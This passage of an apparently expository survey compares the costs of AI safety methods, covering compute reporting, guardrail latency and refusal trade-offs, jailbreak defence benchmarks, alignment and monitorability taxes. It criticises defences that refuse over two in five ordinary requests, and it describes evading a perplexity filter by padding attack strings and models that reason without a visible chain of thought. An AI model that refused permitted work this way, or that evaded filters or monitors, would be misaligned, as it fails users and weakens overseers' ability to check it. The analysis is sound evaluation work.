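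Submissions most often left out the information readers most need to work out total compute. Fewer than half reported running time, and fewer than half reported the number of hyperparameter trials, which is H in the Green AI formula. Readers can sometimes find the missing information in the code, but only 46% of submissions linked to any. Among those that didn't, 30% reported all the efficiency items and 21% reported none. Submissions that reported running time had an acceptance rate 4.3 percentage points above the average, so authors had little reason to fear disclosure, though the difference could simply mean that careful authors write better papers.

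ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for these conferences, has since created a broader checklist based largely on this one and the NeurIPS one. For *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find the GPUs named in 13,921 papers from three language-processing conferences, after testing it on 400 papers that people had labelled. The share of papers naming a GPU model rose from about 30% in 2020 to 57% in 2025, and the share also giving the number of GPUs rose from about 15% to 49%.

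This large change happened while authors were filling in checklists, but that doesn't prove the checklists caused it. The study has no comparison group of conferences without checklists, and it starts in the year the checklist was introduced.

Readers need the running time as well as the hardware to estimate a paper's total compute. The median setup reported in 2025 had a theoretical peak of 1,248 trillion operations per second, so it could perform at most 4.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs in an hour and 3.2 × 10²¹ in 30 days, a 720-fold difference. Chen and colleagues checked 240 papers that reported GPUs for any indication of the compute used, such as hours, number of runs or tokens, and found that 92 of them (38%) gave one. The audit covered only the passages that the language model had extracted, so it may have missed running times given elsewhere. But if the share is roughly right, only about one in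 five of all the papers gave any indication of compute used, because only half named a GPU model. These indications took such different forms that Chen's team couldn't convert them into a common unit.

Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) give better-known and bleaker figures in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*. They studied 6,517 papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models, and report that 16.51% gave the number of GPUs and 12.86% gave inference times. The label on the second figure is misleading because Hao's team also used a language model to extract the information, and under the heading "inference time" they asked it for any passage containing GPU time, which could equally be training time.

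The first figure is probably too low. Two researchers on Hao's team read 312 of the papers without seeing the model's answers. They reported finding GPU numbers in 172 papers, while the model found them in 116. If the model missed a third of the numbers across all 6,517 papers, the true share would be about 24%. The model may have missed so many because the team asked it 18 questions about each paper, on topics ranging from funding to data storage. Chen's team gave the same model short passages and asked only about hardware, and it found about 80% of the GPU models and counts.

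However, the 172 may be the number of papers in which the model found no GPU count. Survey respondents told Hao's team how many GPUs they had used for 288 of the 312 papers, and 288 − 116 is exactly 172. The counts for GPU type and GPU hours match the paper's percentages for missing information in the same way. If 172 is the number without a count, then 116 of the 312 papers, or 37%, gave one. This is still more than twice 16.51%, perhaps because researchers who volunteer for a survey about compute are also more willing to report it.

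The survey better supports requiring totals. For 140 papers, Hao and colleagues could compare the number of GPUs stated in the paper with the number the first author reported to them. In 65 cases (46%) the author had used more GPUs than the paper stated, and in 21 cases (15%) fewer. Some respondents explained that the extra GPUs could have been used for experiments left out of the final paper. Others had used several setups and reported only the one that ran most of the experiments. Published GPU counts therefore tend to be too low.

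Hao's team also observed that conferences with enforced requirements tend to have higher reporting rates. But enforcement only produces the data that the form requires. CVPR introduced a mandatory compute form in 2026, but the only technical section authors had to complete was a description of their hardware, which takes about five minutes. The compute needed to reproduce the main result and the total for the project, including failed attempts, were both optional. After questions from authors, CVPR clarified that those who preferred to give no data could submit the form with an explanation. Completing more sections made a paper eligible for awards.

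CVPR also kept the forms from reviewers and promised to publish only anonymous, aggregated results. This protects authors from being marked down for using a lot of compute or very little, but a developer who reads one of the papers can't see its form. The data can still show patterns across the field. For example, an attendee's blog post, *61. CVPR 2026 Recap* (mlhonk, 2026), reports that acceptance correlated strongly with having more GPUs.

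### Research compute and serving compute

Even if every paper reported its total research compute, developers still wouldn't know how much compute a method uses in deployment, which is the figure they most need. Suppose the refusal training in the table is compared with a guard model of 8 billion parameters that took a tenth as much compute to develop, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. A developer who ranked the two by total research compute would choose the guard. But the guard uses 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs for every token it checks, while the retrained model uses no extra compute as long as its answers stay the same length. After about 68 billion tokens, the two methods would have used the same amount of compute, including development. A service with a million requests a day, each with 1,000 tokens, would reach that point in 68 days.

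The total also overstates the compute needed to adopt a method. A developer who can reuse the published settings and data needs to repeat only the final run, which accounts for less than 5% of the total in the table. The number of earlier runs is still useful, because a method that needed 20 attempts on one model may need many more on another.

When a method involves no training, nearly all of the total compute would have gone into testing. Four of the seven papers compared in the last section describe such methods. The attack on SmoothLLM took about 256,000 queries to produce one working string, so a team that tested its defence against many such attacks would report a much higher total than a team that tested against a few. Reviewers or developers who favoured low totals would therefore be rewarding weak testing.

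Schwartz and colleagues accept that efficient inference can matter more than efficient training once a model is in production. But their formula counts training examples and has no term for the number of requests the model will serve.

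## The case for reporting several measures together

Adding a second figure for compute per request would fill that gap, but the two figures would still leave out delay, memory and refusals. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab et al., 2021) argues that any measure of efficiency can mislead on its own, because a model that looks efficient by one measure can look inefficient by another. The paper is about machine learning in general, but its argument applies equally to safety methods.

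### How the ranking of models reverses

Some models reuse the same parameters across layers. A model whose 12 layers share one set stores a twelfth as many parameters as a model whose layers each have their own, but it does the same amount of arithmetic and runs no faster. Dehghani's team found that one such design, the Universal Transformer, did well against the ordinary transformer for its number of parameters but poorly for its FLOPs.

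The Switch Transformer, a sparse mixture-of-experts model like Qwen3-30B-A3B, performed poorly for its number of parameters but well for its FLOPs and speed. But cutting FLOPs doesn't increase speed by the same factor, because sparse models spend time sending each token to the right sub-network, and current hardware is slow at skipping zeros scattered among a model's parameters.

Two models can use the same number of FLOPs and still run at different speeds. Layers have to run one after another, but hardware can do much of the arithmetic within a layer in parallel, so a deep, narrow model tends to be slower than a shallow, wide one. Dehghani and colleagues tested this on an image-recognition model by varying its depth and width. The table shows three of the eleven versions.

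| Version | Parameters (millions) | FLOPs per image (billions) | Time per image (ms) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 narrow layers | 65.0 | 2.98 | 0.43 | 58.8% |
| 48 narrow layers | 93.4 | 4.43 | 0.64 | 61.8% |
| 12 wide layers | 101.5 | 4.44 | 0.35 | 58.3% |

The 48-layer version takes 83% longer than the wide one for almost the same FLOPs. A reader who saw only parameter counts and FLOPs would reject the wide version, because the 32-layer one is more accurate with fewer parameters and FLOPs. But the wide version takes 19% less time than the 32-layer one and is only half a point less accurate, so a developer who cares about latency might well choose it.

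### How researchers can game training time

Training time is also a weak measure because researchers can shorten it without improving the method. Lowering the learning rate (how far each step changes the model) early in training makes the model improve quickly and then level off at a worse final score. Dehghani and colleagues compared two training schedules for the same image model, and the short one was ahead at first but finished well behind.

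A claim that a new method does almost as well as an older one in a tenth of the time proves little, because the older method may never have been tuned for speed and might do better if it were. Reaching a fixed target first doesn't show that a method is better either. A safety method that teaches a model to refuse 90% of harmful requests in half the time may never reach 95%. Counting training steps instead of hours doesn't help, because a step can contain any amount of work, and methods such as Lookahead Defense make each step longer.

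The paper recommends reporting all available indicators and plotting quality against each of them. It also asks researchers to limit their claims to the exact setup they tested, because nobody can measure running time on every kind of hardware. The team concedes that most indicators agree within a single family of models. Researchers comparing three sizes of the same guard model might therefore need only one indicator, but those comparing a guard model against a probe or safety training need several.

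### Security, efficiency and utility

Safety researchers later made a similar case for guardrails, the checks that developers place around a model. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, proposed the Security-Efficiency-Utility framework, which has five measures:

- The attack success rate is the share of attacks that get a harmful answer past both the guardrail and the model.
- The pass rate is the share of attacks that the guardrail lets through, whatever the model then does.
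- Extra delay = T(guardrail + model) − T(model), where T is the average response time.
- Extra memory = M(guardrail + model) − M(model), where M is the peak GPU memory.
- False positive rate = harmless requests blocked ÷ all harmless requests.

A latency figure can mislead readers unless it is reported with the rate of wrongly refused requests. Suppose a guardrail spends g seconds checking each prompt before the model starts, and blocks a share b of harmless requests. If an answer takes T seconds and a refusal takes no time, the average response to a harmless request takes g + (1 − b)T seconds, so the extra delay is g − bT. With g = 0.5, T = 10 and b = 10%, the extra delay is −0.5 seconds. The guardrail appears to speed up the service, but only because a tenth of harmless requests get no answer. Wang and colleagues found negative delays for some guardrails that check prompts in tests with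 attacks, which should be blocked, but the same saving on harmless requests would be a fault.

The team tested nine guardrails in 13 configurations against nine kinds of attack. With no guardrail, 23.7% of attacks on Llama-3-8B succeeded. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, lowered this rate the most, to 13.5%, but it was among the slowest and used the most memory. SelfDefend, which several members of the team had designed, added almost no delay, but one version blocked 22.1% of the harmless but harmful-sounding prompts in the OR-Bench test set. Attacks succeeded more often with SmoothLLM (30.3%) than with no guardrail. Most of that increase came from one attack that spreads a harmful request over several turns.

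Prompt Guard, a classifier with 86 million parameters, shows why the framework has two security measures. It needed almost no time or memory, and only 16.3% of attacks on Llama-3 succeeded with it in place, nearly the same as with GuardReasoner. But Prompt Guard let through 59.7% of attacks, and Llama-3's own refusals stopped many of those. On Vicuna-13B, which has weaker safety training, 34.3% of attacks succeeded with Prompt Guard and 15.6% with GuardReasoner.

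Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, extended the approach in October to robots controlled by a language model. They divided the average time per task with a guardrail by the average time without it. They also warned that checking every action may lower the control frequency, which is how often the robot can act. If a robot acts twice a second and each check takes half a second, it can act only once a second. Their tests, run in a household simulator, measured time per task but not control frequency.

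RoboSafe, which uses a language model to reason about each action, prevented the most harm of the six guardrails. It cut the share of harmful instructions that ended in harm from 47.7% to 5.8%. It also blocked 91% of safe instructions, and tasks took 4.45 times as long with one planning model and 20.4 times as long with another. These ratios understate the slowdown because a blocked task ends early. AgentSpec, which applies fixed rules, made tasks only 3% longer and blocked 3.4% of safe instructions, but 35.6% of harmful ones still ended in harm.

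Figures reported side by side can also have different units. *DreamGuard* (2026), a guardrail for AI agents, measures delay per check but false positives per task, so a task counts as a false positive if the guardrail intervenes by mistake at any step. In a task with 20 checks, the total delay is 20 times the reported figure. If each check had a 1% chance of a mistaken intervention, independent of the others, 18% of such tasks would have at least one.

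### Eleven defences on the same models

The broadest comparison of jailbreak defences on several kinds of cost comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose table of missing costs appeared earlier. They ran eleven defences on six open models and measured four things:

- the share of unsafe XSTest prompts that the model accepted;
- refusals of harmless prompts from XSTest and of ordinary requests from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations;
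- accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics), IFEval (following instructions) and the health, law and mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro;
- the tokens, time and energy used on Open Assistant requests.

The next table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The accuracy column gives the average change across the five tests, and the refusal column counts only full refusals. The table omits PriorityGoal, an instruction to put safety before helpfulness, which cut accuracy on GSM8K from 81% to 8%.

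| Defence | How it works | Unsafe prompts accepted | Ordinary requests refused | Accuracy (points) | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.5% | 1.6% | – | – |
| Perplexity filter | blocks improbable text | 7.0% | 42.9% | −0.3 | +8% |
| Llama Guard | second model checks the answer | 6.0% | 2.8% | −12.2 | −1% |
| Self-Exam | model checks its own answer | 7.5% | 5.1% | −1.1 | +12% |
| Self-Defend | second copy checks the prompt | 1.5% | 4.4% | −10.1 | +8% |
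| Intention Analysis | model first states the user's intention | 2.0% | 9.1% | −26.9 | +32% |
| In-context defence | examples of safe behaviour in the prompt | 6.5% | 4.3% | −4.1 | −19% |
| Self-Reminder | reminder to act responsibly | 3.0% | 2.8% | −24.1 | −10% |
| Self-Paraphrase | model rewords the prompt | 31.5% | 5.1% | −29.3 | +13% |
| Retokenization | splits words into unusual tokens | 16.5% | 24.3% | −25.9 | −9% |
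| SmoothLLM | answers several altered copies | 7.0% | 1.6% | −9.7 | +502% |

Zhang's team reports that SmoothLLM increases latency and energy use by more than 400%. By the team's own figures, the increase is about 500%, as the time per request rose from 12.5 to 75.2 seconds and the energy from 3,005 to 17,883 joules.

Llama Guard's overhead looks different depending on the measure. It raised the number of input tokens from 67 to 789, and the paper names it and SmoothLLM as having the largest overhead. It processed 2.3 times as many tokens as the undefended model, counting input and output together, so by the 2N rule it would more than double the compute if the guard is about as large as the main model. Yet latency and energy hardly changed, probably because a model processes all its input at once, so 700 extra input tokens take far less time than 700 extra output tokens. Llama Guard would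 therefore appear to have a large overhead in a paper that reported only tokens, and almost none in one that reported only latency.

Here too, average accuracy doesn't show where the losses fall. Llama Guard left scores on mathematics almost unchanged but cut accuracy from 53% to 15% on the health questions and from 31% to 9% on the law questions. Both the losses and the safety gains also depend on the model. Self-Defend had no effect on Llama's GSM8K score, but it cut Qwen2's from 80% to 50% and Mistral's from 55% to 1%. PriorityGoal was the best of the eleven methods at stopping unsafe requests on DeepSeek's model and among the worst on Llama.

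### The filter that looked cheap

The perplexity filter would come out very well in a paper that reported only accuracy and running cost. Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, block a prompt of n tokens if its log perplexity exceeds a threshold:

log perplexity = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens)

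The filter targets the same kind of attack string as SmoothLLM and can detect these strings because they usually look like gibberish. Suppose the model gives each token of ordinary text a probability of 0.1 and each token of the string a probability of 0.0001. Ordinary text then has a log perplexity of 2.3, and the string has 9.2. A prompt with 20 tokens of each averages about 5.8, so a threshold of 4 would block it. If the attacker puts 180 ordinary tokens before the string instead of 20, the average falls to 3.0 and the prompt gets through. Jain's team therefore also tried checking the prompt in windows of ten tokens, where the string still scores 9.2.

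According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a good implementation of the filter might add no compute, because the main model already calculates the probabilities the filter needs. The filter also left accuracy almost unchanged in Zhang's tests. It lowered no score by more than 1.3 points on Llama, Mistral and Qwen2, the three models in the accuracy table.

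But with the method, the six models fully refused between 42.9% and 44.9% of ordinary Open Assistant requests, compared with 1.6% to 2.8% without it. On a service with a million such requests a day, refusals would rise from about 20,000 to more than 400,000. Nearly all the rates are multiples of about 0.4 percentage points, so they probably come from about 250 requests rather than the 1,000 the paper mentions. Even with 250 requests, the margin of error is only about six percentage points.

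The accuracy tests probably missed the problem because exam questions are carefully written and easy for a language model to predict, while people's own requests contain typing errors, fragments and pasted material. The Gemini paper warns that code, web addresses and mathematics can also have high perplexity, so a single threshold may not suit every topic. XSTest's prompts are short, clean sentences, and the results on them fit this explanation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that defences refuse more of XSTest's prompts than of ordinary requests because XSTest's prompts sound dangerous, but the perplexity filter refused a smaller share of them on all six models. On Llama, it refused 18.0% of the harmless XSTest prompts.

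The token and latency figures may also make the method look better than it is. If the filter refused 43% of requests, the average Llama answer should have shrunk from 504 tokens to about 290, plus a few for the refusals, but it grew to 544. The most likely explanation is that Zhang's team averaged over answered requests only, so the 8% increase in latency doesn't reflect the experience of users whose requests were refused.

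In return, the filter stopped very little in these tests. Unsafe acceptance on Llama fell from 7.5% to 7.0%, which is one prompt in 200. XSTest isn't quite a fair test of the filter, because its unsafe prompts are plainly worded and the filter is designed to flag gibberish. Wang and colleagues found that it cut the success rate of the attack it was meant for from 89% to 3% on Vicuna-13B, but it let through every prompt from the other eight attacks.

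Despite the refusals, Zhang and colleagues recommend simple filters of this kind as "often the safest default" for general-purpose assistants. They reason, correctly, that such filters preserve accuracy and add little overhead. But their refusal table shows more than two in five ordinary requests being turned away, and few people would use an assistant that did this. Three years earlier, Jain's team found that its filters blocked 6% to 9% of harmless prompts on average, rounded this to one in ten, and called such a loss "untenable". Papers should report several measures because readers can catch a mistake like this only if refusals are included. Even then, authors may publish all the right figures and base their advice on only some of them.

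The refusal rate depends heavily on the threshold and the prompts. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the same kind of filter had the best false-positive score of all 13 configurations. They used OR-Bench prompts and set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a set of plainly worded harmful requests. Zhang's team doesn't state its threshold. Papers therefore need to report both the threshold and the prompts alongside a false positive rate.

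Jain's team suggested that the filter would be better used to send suspicious prompts to another check than to refuse them. The filter would then be the first stage of a cascade, and at Zhang's rates the second stage would receive about 43% of ordinary traffic.

### Choosing without a single ranking

A reader with five figures for each of 13 guardrails still doesn't know which to choose, so Wang and colleagues rescaled each measure from 0 (the worst guardrail) to 1 (the best) and averaged the five scores. Prompt Guard came first with 0.83. The version of GuardReasoner that checks prompts came last with 0.51, although it was the best at stopping attacks.

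That order depends on giving each measure a fifth of the weight. If attack success had 83% of the weight and the other four measures shared the rest equally, the same version of GuardReasoner would move from last place to first. The scores also depend on which guardrails are compared. Adding one extremely slow guardrail would push the delay scores of all the others towards 1, leaving almost no difference between those scores.

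A Pareto comparison needs no weights. One method beats another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one, and the methods that no other method beats form the Pareto frontier. Sometimes one method is better on every measure. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), for example, reports fewer false alarms than a traditional classifier (0.4% against 5.9%), fewer missed violations (1.5% against 3.5%) and a shorter average delay (22 milliseconds against 39 in the classifier's faster mode). This result still needs some caution because the two systems ran on different kinds of chip. COGNIT-Guard's false-alarm rate also comes from one error in 238 harmless cases, so the true rate could be above 2%.

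More often, the frontier excludes very few methods. Wang and colleagues' published scores put 12 of the 13 configurations on it. The exception is GradSafe, which Prompt Guard beats on all five measures. Each added measure gives a method another chance to be best at something, so reporting more measures can leave the reader with more methods to choose from.

The frontier works better on Zhang's results for Llama. Of the ten defences in the table, four drop out:

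- Self-Exam accepts as many unsafe prompts as the undefended model and is worse on the other three measures.
- Self-Defend beats Intention Analysis on all four.
- Self-Reminder beats Retokenization on all four.
- Llama Guard, among others, beats Self-Paraphrase on all four.

The perplexity filter stays on the frontier because no other defence preserved accuracy so well. It also beats the undefended model by one unsafe prompt, and a Pareto comparison counts that difference as real. The frontier can therefore rule out methods that are clearly worse than another, but it can't show that a method is unusable.

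Developers can narrow the choice further by setting limits that a method must meet whatever its other strengths. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) gives an example from road traffic, where safety-critical messages between vehicles and their surroundings can tolerate less than 150 milliseconds of extra delay. The paper measures this delay at the 95th percentile, the time that only the slowest 5% of responses exceed. A method can exceed such a limit even when its average delay is below it. In its slower mode, the classifier in the COGNIT-Guard tests took 85 milliseconds on average but 164 at the 95th percentile.

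Suppose a developer using Llama-3.1-8B will accept at most 5% refusals of ordinary requests and at most 10% more latency. The first limit removes the perplexity filter and the second removes SmoothLLM. Four of the ten defences remain: Llama Guard, Self-Defend, in-context defence and Self-Reminder. In-context defence loses 4.1 points of accuracy and accepts 6.5% of unsafe prompts, while Self-Defend loses 10.1 points and accepts 1.5%. To choose between these two, the developer has to decide whether stopping another 5% of unsafe prompts is worth losing another six points of accuracy.

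## The case for stating the cost as one price in compute

Choosing between in-context defence and Self-Defend is hard because lost accuracy and unsafe prompts have no common unit. One proposal is to convert lost accuracy into the compute needed to regain it, since developers know what compute costs them but few know what a benchmark point is worth. If regaining the 4.1 points lost to in-context defence took 20% more compute, and regaining the 10.1 points lost to Self-Defend took 60% more, then stopping another 5% of unsafe prompts would add 40% of the original compute bill.

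Leike proposed this conversion in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. If an unaligned model scores Z on some task, and the aligned version needs T% more inference compute to reach Z, the alignment tax on that task is T%:

T = 100 × (compute per request to regain Z − original compute per request) ÷ original compute per request

A single compute price helps predict whether developers will adopt a method. Companies that rent access to a model can easily switch to a competitor's, so Leike thinks even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. He would accept a much higher tax for AI systems that do alignment research. If that research would otherwise cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a 1,000% tax would raise its cost to only 11%.

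Expressing lost capability as compute also puts it in the same unit as inference overhead, so a developer can combine the two. For example, safety training might lower accuracy enough that regaining it takes 30% more compute, and a guard model might add 11%. If the guard checks only the answers that users receive, the total increase is 41%. If it also checks the extra answers that the main model writes and discards, the total is 1.3 × 1.11 − 1, or 44%.

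### Best-of-2, best-of-4 and the need for a convention

Leike illustrates the definition with best-of-n sampling, which means releasing the best of n answers. Using best-of-2 on every task is a 100% tax. Using best-of-4 on 10% of tasks is a 30% tax, because it adds three answers on those tasks to the one that the model would have written anyway. Total compute is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times the original. Leike gives the tax as 40% because he multiplies 10% by 4 instead of 3.

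The 100% figure for best-of-2 counts only the extra answer, but the 40% figure for the second method counts every answer. Counting every answer would make best-of-2 a 200% tax. Counting only extra compute would lower the second method's tax to 30%, so a developer with 35% of compute to spare would accept it at that figure but reject it at 40%. A reporting standard therefore has to specify that T counts only extra compute.

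The standard has to settle other details too. The 30% figure is correct only if the difficult tasks have answers of average length. If those answers are three times as long as the others, they account for 0.3 of every 1.2 units of original compute, and writing each of them three more times adds 0.9 units, a tax of 75%. The 30% figure also depends on identifying in advance which tasks need four answers. If the service can't do that, it has to write four for every task, and the tax is 300%. None of these figures includes the compute used to pick the best answer.

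Even the term "alignment tax" is ambiguous. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the model's benchmark score before safety training minus its score afterwards. A reported tax of 5% could therefore mean a loss of five points of accuracy or 5% more compute.

### OpenAI's monitorability tax

A more recent measure similarly expresses a safety property in terms of compute. Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, and a monitor, such as a second model, can read it for signs of deception or cheating. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of a model's behaviour. The team trained a family of models spanning a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding. It tested each model at several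 levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model writes before answering.

OpenAI found that a small model reasoning at length could match the capability of a large model reasoning briefly, and that the small model was easier to monitor. The small model needs more inference compute to do this, and OpenAI calls the extra compute a monitorability tax. Like Leike's T, the tax is measured at a fixed level of capability.

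The 2N rule shows how such a tax could arise. A model with 70 billion parameters uses 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs to write 1,000 tokens. If a model with 8 billion parameters needs 12,000 tokens to do as well, it uses 1.92 × 10¹⁴, a tax of 37%. The delay could grow much more than the compute. If the small model writes each token four times as fast, its users still wait three times as long. OpenAI's comparison leaves out this delay, as the team acknowledges.

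OpenAI also uses "monitorability tax" for a loss of capability. A developer with compute to spare could have the large model reason for longer or switch to the small one, which is slightly less capable for the same compute but much easier to monitor. This version of the tax is measured in test scores rather than compute. The announcement describes the capability loss as small, but its text gives no figure for either version. The team trained each model only once, so chance differences between training runs could have affected the comparison, and one of the models was noticeably out of line with the others.

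In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the test data with *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* and committed OpenAI to reporting monitorability for future frontier reasoning models. They plot monitorability against the length of the reasoning. To work out the tax, a developer also needs to know how capable models of different sizes are at each length.

The tax may also have changed since OpenAI measured it. According to *astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card for OpenAI's Astra model, Astra is much better than its predecessor Sol at completing tasks without any chain of thought, and monitoring works substantially less well on it. Using more compute for longer reasoning may reveal less if a model can do the important thinking without writing it down.

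### Pricing a loss in training compute

Researchers have also expressed performance losses as amounts of training compute. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set, and researchers hope that people can interpret these features. The rewriting is imperfect, so the model performs worse if it continues its computation from the rewritten activations.

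Earlier work measured this damage against a model whose activations at that point were all set to zero. On that scale, OpenAI's autoencoder with 16 million features recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's performance. Gao and colleagues thought it more natural to estimate how much pretraining compute would produce a model as good as GPT-4 with the autoencoder inserted, and found that it was 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4.

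Both figures can be right because setting the activations to zero damages the model so badly. Suppose the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, is normally 2 and rises to 14 with the activations at zero. Recovering 98.2% of the difference leaves a loss of about 2.22, or 11% above normal. In the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues, loss falls only as the 0.05 power of compute, so a model trained with about 13% of the compute would also have a loss 11% above normal.

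This price in compute would apply to a safety method that edited the features and had the model continue from the edited version, but not to a developer who only reads the features, since reading them leaves the model unchanged.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used the same idea to measure improvements. They define the compute-equivalent gain as C′/C, where C is the compute used to train a model and C′ is the compute needed to reach the improved score without the improvement. In one of their cases, a new way of training a checker for mathematical answers raised the score by 8 points. A model pretrained with about 200 times as much compute scored 20 points higher. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, 8 points correspond to 200^(8/20), or about 8 times as much compute.

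The same formula can convert a loss of 8 points into compute, but the result depends on the benchmark. If 200 times the compute raised the score by 40 points instead of 20, the 8 points would equal only a factor of 200^(8/40), or 2.9, in compute. Davidson and colleagues' estimates vary far more than this, even for a single method. In the next table, Toolformer is a model that can use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, and Minerva is a model fine-tuned on scientific and mathematical text.

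| Method | Task | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | facts, mathematics and dates | over 20 |
| Toolformer | question answering | over 7 |
| Toolformer | translation | 1 (no gain) |
| Minerva | MATH (competition problems) | 1,700 |
| Minerva | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5 |
| InstructGPT | following instructions | over 3,900 |
| InstructGPT | many standard language benchmarks | no gain |

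The InstructGPT rows matter most here because InstructGPT was trained for alignment. The tax on following instructions was hugely negative, although Leike's team saw losses on other tests. Davidson and colleagues call the 3,900 figure overly optimistic because the training directly optimised what the raters were judging. They also suspect that some of the highest Minerva estimates reflect a poor fit to the scaling trend. A huge gain can just mean that more training compute barely helps on that task, and the measure is meaningless where more compute doesn't help at all.

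Davidson's team also points out that an equally valid definition could give a different value. For a loss in capability, one definition measures how much less compute an unprotected model would need to match the protected model's score, and the other measures how much more compute the protected model would need to match the unprotected one. Say an unprotected model scores 40 with 10²³ FLOPs and 50 with 10²⁴, while the protected version scores 40 with 10²⁴ and 55 with 10²⁵. By the first definition, protection wastes nine-tenths of the compute, a factor of 10. By the second, the protected model needs 10^(10/15), or 4.6, times as much compute to reach 50.

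### Two recent uses, for removing knowledge

Developers can also make a model safer by keeping dangerous knowledge out of it during pretraining. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserve a small part of the model for that knowledge. They let text labelled as dangerous update only that part, then set its weights to zero after training, which removes the knowledge. They tested the method on a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, using biology as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

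The team reports a loss of general knowledge equivalent to a 5% compute penalty, but writes in the paper's introduction that the method slows training by 6%. The two figures could be the same result under different conventions. A training run that wastes 5.4% of its compute needs 5.7% more (1/0.946 − 1) to make up for it, and these round to 5% and 6%. The difference hardly matters at this size, but for the autoencoder in GPT-4, "90% of the compute lost" and "900% more compute needed" would describe the same result.

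A 5% overhead on training is also very different from a 5% overhead on inference. For a model like Chinchilla, the training overhead would be 2.9 × 10²² FLOPs, incurred once, and the inference overhead would be 7 × 10⁹ FLOPs on every token. At a billion tokens a day, the inference overhead would take more than 11 years to add up to the training overhead. The paper therefore has to state which kind of compute its percentage refers to.

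The simpler alternative, removing biology articles from the training data, improved general knowledge. Shilov and colleagues kept the total training compute the same, so the filtered models trained more on other subjects and did better on them than the unfiltered model. But removing only biology articles made the model worse at related subjects such as medicine and chemistry.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) uses a compute price to measure its method's benefit rather than its cost. When individual tokens about the unwanted subject were removed from the training data, the largest models learned about as much of the subject as ordinary models trained with less than a 7,000th of the compute. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about a 30th of the compute. A high price is good here because the aim is to make the model worse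 at one subject. Averaging it with the price on other subjects would mix the method's benefit with its cost.

### Predicting the tax from an angle

A developer can calculate all these figures only after applying the method and measuring the damage. *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) proposes a way to predict, before any safety training, which abilities will suffer. The theory treats a model's activations as points in a space with thousands of dimensions, and assumes that safety and each capability correspond to directions in that space.

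The tax rate on a capability is the square of the inner product of the safety direction v and the capability direction c, both of length 1. This equals cos²α, where α is the angle between them, so the rate is 0 at 90 degrees, 0.25 at 60 degrees and 1 at 0 degrees. For several capabilities, Young projects v onto the space that their directions span and squares the length of the projection.

At rate τ, a developer who allows activations to change by at most B can gain at most B√(1 − τ) in safety without changing capabilities. At 60 degrees, this is 87% of the gain possible when capabilities are allowed to change, and at 30 degrees it is 50%. If the developer accepts some capability loss, the best combinations of safety and capability lie on an ellipse whose shape depends only on the angle.

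Young divides the rate into a part that comes from the tasks and a part that comes from packing many features into limited space. The second part shrinks in inverse proportion to the model's width. If a capability's rate is 0.18, with 0.10 from the task and 0.08 from packing, doubling the width would lower it to 0.14, but no width would bring it below 0.10. Persuasive writing might have a permanent tax of this kind, because persuasion and manipulation both depend on understanding what the reader believes.

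The theory also implies that the combined tax of several safety goals isn't simply the sum of their separate taxes. For example, if the directions of two goals have a correlation of −0.25, progress on one tends to set back the other. If their correlations with some capability are 0.5 and −0.5, holding that capability fixed changes the correlation between the goals to (−0.25 + 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0, which removes the conflict.

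These results depend on strong assumptions, most of which Young lists:

- The model represents safety and capabilities as directions, and a few directions are enough to describe safety.
- Safety training changes the model only slightly, so the directions stay where they were.
- Average behaviour is what matters, so the theory doesn't cover deliberate attacks.
- The developer has found the right safety direction. A low tax is worth little if the direction stands for something else.
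- Features overlap by chance when the model packs them together, which the prediction about width requires.

The second assumption is the most doubtful for heavy training. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) studies how later fine-tuning destroys safety, and argues that current defences fail because they ignore the curvature of parameter space. On that account, the sensitive directions move during training, so an angle measured beforehand could soon be out of date. *The Geometry of Forgetting* does include curvature, through a matrix F that measures how sensitive aligned behaviour is to each change in the parameters. An update δ damages alignment by ½δᵀFδ, so doubling an update quadruples the damage. Its alignment tax is the performance lost on a new task because the developer must limit this damage.

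The evidence for Young's theory is still weak. It fits five earlier findings, but Young accepts that other theories based on angles would too. In one case, the theory predicts that a small update to a model of width 4,096 should disturb each capability by about 0.2%, and the experiment found losses within 1%, a test many theories would pass. Squaring the inner product also removes its sign, so τ is the same whether a step towards safety strengthens a capability or weakens it.

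A developer could use a correct τ to predict that safety training will affect mathematics more than translation. But even a correct τ wouldn't be a price, because the developer couldn't use it to work out how many FLOPs it would take to undo the damage.

### What more compute cannot restore

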